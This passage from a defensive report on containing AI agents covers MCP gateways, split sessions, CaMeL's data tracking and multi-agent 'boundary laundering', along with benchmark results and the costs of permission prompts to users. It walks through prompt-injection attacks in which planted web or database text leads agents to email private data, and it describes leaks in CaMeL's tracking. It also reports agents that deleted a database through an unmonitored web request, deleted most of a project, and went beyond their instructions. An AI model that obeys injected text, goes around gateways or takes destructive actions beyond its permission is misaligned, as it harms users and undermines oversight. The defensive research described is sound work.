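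Hiding tools from the model is a weaker measure than withholding them. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways, some of which list every tool at the start while others let the agent search for tools as it needs them. With the stronger of two models, GPT-5.4, attacks through outside content succeeded substantially less often on gateways with search. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks planted in tools, presumably because the agent never read most tool descriptions. But the agent could still load any tool it searched for, so it had access to the same tools.

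### Splitting the supplier task

Suppose the host splits the supplier task into two sessions. The first has only the search tool, and the second has only the file reader and the mail tool. The hidden instruction is now in the first session, which can't read private files or send mail.

The second session still needs the results of the first. If the host passes them on as a free-text summary, the summary may include the attacker's instruction, reworded as a helpful suggestion such as "the supplier asks you to send last year's price list to this address". The second session has no search tool, but it has read untrusted text, so all three properties are present again.

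The host can prevent this by accepting only certain fields from the first session, such as a price that must be a number and a delivery date that must be a date. A number cannot contain an instruction. The table compares the possible divisions.

| Division | Does it stop the theft? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Network: the agent's container can contact only the search service and the mail server | No | Have the file emailed through the permitted mail server |
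| Credentials: the agent can save drafts but not send them | Yes, unless the user sends the draft unread | Put private text in a draft |
| Tools: two sessions, with a free-text summary passed between them | No | Put the instruction in the summary |
| Tools and data: two sessions, with only a price and a date passed between them | Yes | Supply a false price or date |

The host has to keep sessions apart in the underlying program as well as in the interface. Pirch and colleagues found that on all four of their agents, one user could extract data from another user's session, and on three, the user could also alter it. Each user had a separate conversation with the agent, but the program behind it did not isolate those conversations from each other.

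### How CaMeL tracks data

Fixed fields are too rigid for many tasks. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows an agent to handle free text by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its main parts: a planning model that never reads untrusted data, a quarantined model that reads it but cannot call tools, and an interpreter, which is a program that runs the plan and checks each tool call. The supplier task would go like this:

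1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. The program searches for the supplier, extracts the terms, reads the notes, compares the two and emails the result to the colleague.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the web page as a value labelled untrusted. The planning model does not see it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the terms from the page. A hidden instruction may corrupt its answer, but it has no tools to misuse.
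4. The interpreter reads the notes and labels them private. Anything computed from the notes and the web page carries both labels.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, such as whether this recipient may receive text from these notes.

The hidden instruction cannot add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before the agent opened the web page. The policy check would matter if the user had asked the agent to write to the address on the supplier's website. The program would then already contain an email, and the attacker could choose its recipient. The interpreter can refuse to send private notes to that address because it records that the address came from an untrusted page.

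### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel applications, and 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in a run of CaMeL's released code. Four succeeded against SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, and 24 against Progent, which restricts tool calls with written policies. CaMeL also completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the other two. This may have improved its security score, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to do what the attacker wants.

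Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined how much each part of the design contributes to such a score. They reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task doesn't include, so writing the plan in advance should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the action the attacker needs, such as a payment, and only a check on the data can help.

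CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, attacks on one model succeeded in three of 141 runs in the harder group. Two attacks in the supposedly easy group also succeeded. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop that would call whichever tool the file named. Because the plan fixed no actions in advance, the attacker could choose them.

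The original evaluation of CaMeL also recorded two successful injections. According to Garby and colleagues, one was a scoring artefact, since the benchmark counted an attack as successful when the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. In the other, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had replaced the document's contents. No data-tracking system can block this attack without also refusing the user, who did ask the agent to do what the document said.

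Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. If a program changes a variable only when a secret meets some condition, CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens. CaMeL doesn't mark the variable when the program leaves it alone, although the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to disclose whether a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the tracking does not cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

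Their own system, LLMbda, labels every value at every step, and a computer has checked the proofs that its tracking is sound. An agent built on it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. Both failures involved the replaced payment document. Proofs can rule out errors in the tracking, but they assume the developer has labeled the data sources correctly, and a plan can still treat an untrustworthy document as trusted.

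### When protected agents talk to each other

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when one protected agent gives work to another, using GPT-5.2 throughout. A coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

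The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. The coordinating agent's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. CaMeL treats a request as trusted, so the notification agent's planning model read the instruction and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent handled as untrusted reached the next agent as a trusted instruction.

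They also prove that the problem is general. If agents can include an untrusted tool's output in their requests to one another, an attacker's text can change an agent's plan for at least one user request, even if every agent is secure by itself.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. The interpreter enforces the split. They measured the effect by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacked tasks per model.

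| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The remaining attacks were all cases of boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. The average depends heavily on two older models, though. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would help it against a stronger attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity. They also ran CaMeL without data policies, so they tested whether an attacker could change the agents' actions but not whether data could leak through an action the user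 had requested.

This work is only partly independent of the original, because Ilia Shumailov is an author of both. Garby's team and the SecureClaw team ran CaMeL separately, and Garby's team also found no successful attacks with CaMeL's policies on.

### One place to log, limit and revoke

Somebody has to maintain all these divisions, and a common protocol can make that easier. In the earlier example of a company with 300 custom integrations, each integration has its own code for signing in and calling the service, and perhaps its own log. To record every action its agents take, the company would have to change 300 programs written by different people. If all the calls use MCP, they have the same form and can pass through one gateway, where the company adds the log once. It can also block a tool for every agent with one rule, or cut off a compromised agent from all its tools.

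The best argument that standardization helps containment is that it makes tools easier to control as well as easier to connect, because one gateway works with every compliant host and server. Errico and colleagues propose a gateway as the single point for enforcing a company's rules. One of them works for MintMCP, which sells such gateways, but the argument applies whichever vendor's product the company buys.

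A gateway can also add controls to applications that lack them. Posta, Pathan and Kobler describe one in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*. It handles the token exchanges of company-managed sign-in for hosts that have never implemented them, so an administrator's policy applies to old and home-made agents too. Posta and colleagues also work for gateway and identity companies.

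*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports the most direct test, of a gateway and server that together checked the caller, the permission and the actual resource behind each call. The system blocked all 18 scripted violations and let all 25 legitimate workflows finish. Liu wrote both the rules and the cases, so this result shows that the rules can work together but not what share of real attacks they would stop. In a more realistic test with 24 AgentDojo tasks and a DeepSeek model, the attacker achieved four goals without controls, but every call the attacker wanted failed when the gateway was in place.

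Liu also points out that checks on individual calls can confirm that an agent may write to a certain address, but cannot recognize sensitive text in the message. If the agent in the supplier task is allowed to write to the supplier, the gateway will pass on an email that quotes the company's private notes on the most it is willing to pay. To prevent this, Liu gives the agent a reference to a sensitive document instead of its text. The agent can ask to move the document, and the system checks whether the destination may receive it. This blocked every such leak in the tests, but it doesn't help when the agent has to read the notes to do its job.

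### What a gateway's log leaves out

According to Shen and colleagues, MCP has no built-in audit trail by default, so a company without a gateway may have no record of tool calls.

A gateway can record only what the calls contain. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which draws on experience in regulated finance, reports that tools built without auditing in mind do not take the customer case or session as an input. The log might show that an agent looked up an account at 10:14 but not which customer's complaint it was handling. Adding that information meant changing every tool's interface, the kind of scattered work a gateway was supposed to avoid.

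Central control also gives attackers a central target. A gateway that obtains tokens for every employee and service is in a similar position to Drift, whose stored tokens gave access to hundreds of companies' customer records. Someone who breaks into the gateway could use its tokens and might also be able to alter the log, so services should keep checking permissions themselves. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that adds a layer in front of each service's own authorization. It refuses an action if it cannot record the evidence for it, which protects the log but also means that a storage failure stops the agents.

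### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent with a shell can send a request straight to a service's API, and one with a browser can use the service's website. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with an ordinary web request, so a gateway for MCP calls would not have blocked or recorded it. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls.

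This problem is growing because newer agents increasingly have tools built directly into them. Pirch and colleagues note that researchers used to assume agents would act almost exclusively through MCP, which would have made it a natural place to enforce policy.

The gateway therefore needs network and credential limits to support it. A firewall can prevent the agent's container from contacting anything except the gateway and the model. The services can also accept connections only from the gateway, as in the design that *Mandato* (2026) describes, where the gateway proves its identity with a cryptographic key. If the gateway also keeps the access tokens, a shell command like the one at PocketOS would fail because the agent would have neither a connection to the service nor a token for it.

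Companies can arrange this for agents on their own servers, though an agent that has to browse the web or download software will need exceptions. Someone who adds MCP servers to an application on a home computer usually has no gateway or firewall rules for it. The protocol gives that person's agent the same reach, but an administrator has to set up the containment that the protocol makes possible.

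### Which risks a server or gateway can handle

*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) helps divide this work. It maps ten MCP risks listed by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to the places where a developer could best address their root causes. It also rates how reliable the available controls are. A control got a high rating if a test could prove that it worked and an attacker could not get around it without finding a bug.

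| Where to address the risk | Risks | Reliability of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens; permissions that grow too broad; weak login and access checks | High |
| Server | Tampering with software components; command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing logs; servers that nobody approved | Medium |
| Protocol specification | Poisoned tool descriptions; hidden instructions that redirect the agent; private data spread too widely in the context | Low |

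The last row does not mean that MCP handles those three risks today. Krakauer and Schaad put them there because they think neither a server nor a gateway can remove the cause, which is that instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. They applied the mapping to a company's file-transfer server that they helped develop. The developers tried wrapping outside content in markers labeling it untrusted, but this failed because the specification doesn't define how to recognize such markers or pass them on.

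Their conclusion that only a change to the specification can help is too strong. CaMeL separates instructions from data in the host, which the mapping deliberately leaves out, and it does so without any change to MCP. A change to the specification also wouldn't be enough. Even if the protocol carried labels for untrusted content, a host that put everything into one context would still depend on the model to follow only the right instructions. The labels would help a host like CaMeL's track data from servers its developers had never examined.

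*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns MCP attacks to six layers of the system, including the host. It reports that existing defences concentrate on individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of servers. A host that separates sessions would fill one of those gaps, and server developers cannot do this for it.

### Evidence from real deployments

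The success rates for these designs come from benchmarks, scripted cases and isolated machines. None of these researchers measured how much damage segmentation prevented in organizations that use it. Krakauer and Schaad studied a real product, but they recorded which controls its developers could build and did not count attacks before and after.

Known incidents are a poor substitute because they are a biased sample. The public learned about PocketOS because no division stopped the agent. If a read-only token had blocked the deletion, the agent would have reported an error and the founder would have had no incident to write about. Incidents are therefore useful for studying how divisions fail, but not for estimating how often they succeed.

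OpenAI already advises companies to keep records that distinguish actions a control blocked from those that took effect. Companies could collect better evidence from these records by noting, for each serious attempt, which limit stopped it and what the agent could have reached without that limit. They would also have to check whether the agent then achieved the same thing another way, since a gateway that blocks a call has not contained the agent if a shell command then produces the same result.

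## What barriers cost users, and how to weigh them

Firewall lists, narrow tokens and split sessions take work to set up, and they sometimes stop an agent from doing what its user wants. These problems affect safety as well as convenience, because people often switch off a barrier they find too troublesome.

### Set-up and interruptions

Claude Code can run in a sandbox that limits what its commands can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but demanding to maintain. The user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, while others left important files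 exposed. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent application may offer to rerun it outside. Some users turn the sandbox off after enough of these offers.

Checks that don't involve a person take very little time. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that compares each call with a written policy. Each comparison took 0.2 milliseconds on average. In a test of only 14 calls, the program made the intended decision on 13. It refused the other, a deletion in a temporary folder, when it should have asked the user.

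People are much slower. In an experiment described below, participants took 142 seconds to approve or refuse 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. They had no other work to return to, so a real interruption probably takes longer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

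Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much permission prompts slow users down overall. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, and business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may exist because the most productive teams adopted auto mode first.

### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

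Designs that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, block nearly every attack in tests, but they prevent agents from finishing some ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, with no attacker present.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
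| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Stronger models tend to lose less, though Claude Fable 5 still lost 21 points. Each figure is uncertain by six to nine points, so GPT-5.5's five-point loss with CaMeL on each agent could be due to chance. Its loss was clearer on the benchmark Peters-Gill and colleagues used for attacks, where multi-CaMeL lowered its completion of ordinary tasks from 86.6% to 66.0%. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack there without protection, so its users would have lost a fifth of their tasks for no measured gain. A stronger attacker might have made the protection worthwhile.

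Much of the loss comes from the policies that decide where data may go. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.7 on 21 office messaging tasks. The agent finished 15 tasks without the policies and 5 with them. With the paper's own design, the number fell from 18 to 10. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as their own design did. Some of these failures are unavoidable under a strict policy, because the user has asked for a transfer that the policy forbids.

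Looser designs can finish more tasks with slightly weaker security. In the comparison in *SecureClaw*, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59, but SecureClaw let a few attacks through. That would be a good tradeoff for an agent that sorts a calendar and possibly a bad one for an agent that makes payments.

Newer designs may reduce the loss further. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, which lets the agent keep planning as results arrive instead of fixing its whole plan at the start. Its structure caused failures in only about 4% of tasks. But the test seems to assume that the user approves every disclosure of data, so part of the burden may shift to users, who would have to answer approval prompts.

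The same barrier can cost users much more with one model than with another. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a year, each success saves ten minutes, and an hour of the user's time is worth $60. At the loss rates measured with CaMeL, an agent running GPT-5.5 would finish 54 fewer tasks, worth $540, and one running Claude Fable 5 would finish 214 fewer, worth $2,140.

### When fewer tools help

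Taking tools away from an agent sometimes costs nothing, because a long list makes it harder for the model to choose. The list also takes up space. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that tool definitions can fill more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. (These tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, unrelated to access tokens.)

*HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models on picking the right tool from lists of different lengths. When the list grew from 10 tools to 100, accuracy fell by about ten points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%. These are old, low-cost models, so current ones may do better with long lists. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites several other studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew.

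*Eta Given Delta* (2026) reports a smaller test with a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 25 tasks that involved investigating running software. The agent solved eight tasks with a chat application, a project tracker and a tool for reading system logs, nine with only the log tool, and six with none of the three. Removing the chat application and the tracker did no harm, though one extra task is too few to show that it helped. Removing the log tool as well made the agent's results worse.

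The difficulty is knowing in advance which tools a task needs. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that compares the user's request with 121 tool descriptions and offers the model only the closest matches. This cut the text used for tool definitions by more than 99%. When the program offered a single tool, it was the right one 92.1% of the time. In the remaining cases, the agent would either have to search again or fail.

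As with the gateways described earlier, a shorter tool list improves security only if the agent also loses access to the tools left off it. If a company knows that a group of employees never uses a tool, it should therefore both hide the tool's description and withdraw the agent's permission to call it.

### How people respond to permission prompts

Many agents ask for approval before they act, and users nearly always give it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are safe, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to a proposal they can understand than to a series of commands.

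An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, then replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands.

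The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

Surveys by university researchers also find a lot of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were less careful than the others (70% against 43%), perhaps because they used agents more, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use. In the survey by Salerno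 and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

People do better with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in ordinary language. Participants used one of three permission systems:

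| Permission system | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model approves safe actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants in the rules group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent was already working, and then they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this system. Yan's experiment doesn't explain why they approved more than the other participants did. It also involved no real money or messages, and Yan assigned some of the later participants to the rules group without randomization.

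### Why people build workarounds

An approval prompt prevents only the actions that someone refuses. If the user approves everything, the prompts interrupt the company's work and the agent can still do almost everything it could before. The prompt may also give the user too little information to decide well. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, although the script could do anything.

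Users who grow tired of prompts find ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any command, so in effect they approved almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

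A strict barrier can protect people less than a milder one if it annoys many users into turning it off. Suppose a strict barrier prevents 90% of harmful actions when it is on, but half of its users turn it off. If all users face the same risk, it prevents 45% overall. A milder barrier that prevents 60% and that everyone leaves on would prevent more.

Auto mode attempts such a compromise, but it also makes errors. In tests that Anthropic published in March, auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

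### Competition and the Digital Markets Act

Barriers between systems also make it expensive to change suppliers. Suppose a company has built 20 integrations for one agent application, at two working days each. Rebuilding them for a rival application would take 320 hours, or $19,200 at $60 an hour. If the rival costs $5,000 less a year, the company would need almost four years to recover that, so it will probably stay. With a common protocol, it could connect the rival to the same 20 servers at five minutes each, for $100 in labor.

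Part of Marro and Torr's case against walled gardens is that a service with many users attracts more, so even a better competitor will struggle to win them over. When two services work together, people can use both at once and leave one gradually. Marro and Torr cite research linking lower switching costs with stronger competition, but note that some economists doubt the link always holds.

The European Union has begun to apply this argument to AI assistants. Article 6(7) of its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how this requirement applies to AI. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the aim as equal access to Android features for services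 that compete with Google's own assistant, Gemini.

The decision covers 11 features, which according to BTW Media include voice activation, information about what is happening on the device, models that run on the phone, and actions across apps. Google must include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026) notes that the courts can still review the decision.

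Google warns that this is dangerous because giving outside apps deep permissions in the operating system would bypass safeguards built into the hardware, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). Google has an obvious commercial interest in keeping Gemini's advantage, but its objection still deserves an answer because an assistant that can act across apps can affect a great deal.

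Much of that danger exists with Gemini too, since prompt injection doesn't depend on who made the assistant. Opening Android adds a separate risk that some of the new suppliers will be less careful than Google. The tests of three agent harnesses described earlier suggest that the choice of supplier can matter a lot.

The Commission seems to have accepted part of this objection. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that counts the features slightly differently, explains that only assistants that pass a certification scheme can now use five of them. Certification is a deliberate barrier and probably a sensible one for actions across apps. But Google will run the scheme, so it can decide whether its competitors qualify. An independent tester that held Gemini to the same requirements would keep most of the safety benefit and remove the conflict of interest.

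### A test for each barrier

A simple comparison can help to decide whether a barrier is worth its cost. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of a harmful incident without the barrier, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss if the incident happens, and C the barrier's yearly cost. Keep the barrier if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The cost should include set-up time, interruptions, tasks the agent fails to finish and any money lost by staying with one supplier.

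Suppose a company's permission prompts interrupt people 500 times a year, for one minute each. At $60 an hour, that costs $500. If the prompts lower the annual chance of a $200,000 loss from 2% to 1%, they save an expected $2,000 a year, so the company should keep them. If the possible loss is only $50,000, the expected saving is $500 and the prompts break even. If the possible loss is smaller than that, the company should remove them or find a cheaper barrier.

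Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the company can more easily judge whether the prompts reduce the risk enough to justify their cost. With a possible loss of $200,000 and a cost of $500, the prompts are worth keeping if they lower the chance of the incident by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If each interruption takes only eight seconds, the yearly cost falls to about $67, and the prompts break even at a loss of about $6,700.

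The example assumes that prompts prevent half of all incidents, which seems too high given the results of Anthropic's experiment. If people stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, and harm falls in proportion, the chance of the $200,000 loss drops from 2% to about 1.73%. The prompts then save $544 a year, barely more than they cost. If people stop only 5%, as tired testers did, the prompts save $200 a year, which is less than they cost.

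A company should also count only the protection a barrier adds to those already in place. Auto mode's check missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the human testers caught six of those. If a check already blocks 89% of dangerous actions, the 2% chance falls to 0.22%, and adding 500 human approvals would cost $500 and save about $23 a year.

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,000. A small firm that could not survive the larger loss should pay more than $2,000 to avoid the risk. The company must also include other people's losses in L, because if it counts only its own, it will remove barriers worth keeping. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, for instance, car rental firms and their customers suffered too.

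Companies also need to repeat the calculation as agents change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage one failure could do. If the chance of an incident halves and the possible loss doubles, the expected loss stays the same. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that not using them means giving up more and more, which favours adoption as long as companies can make the products safe.

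### Friction for what cannot be undone

By the same test, deleting data deserves more friction than reading a calendar. Suppose 480 of the company's 500 prompts concern reading ordinary files, while the other 20 concern deletions or payments and provide nearly all of the protection. Removing the 480 file prompts saves $480 a year and gives up almost no protection. The remaining 20 cost $20 and still save nearly $2,000. People would probably also read them more carefully, since they would see one every two or three weeks instead of two every working day.

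Making an action reversible reduces L. If the company can restore a deleted database within two days, the loss might be $2,000 instead of $200,000. Lowering the chance of that loss by one percentage point is then worth only $20, so the company could let the agent delete without asking. This works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The damage was irreversible in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine.

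To make more of these mistakes reversible, they built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its mistakes, and the user reviews the final result once. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. Of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

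Reading can be harmful, because nobody can make an agent or an attacker forget a password. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files, but lets it edit ordinary ones freely. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues made nearly the same distinction. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.
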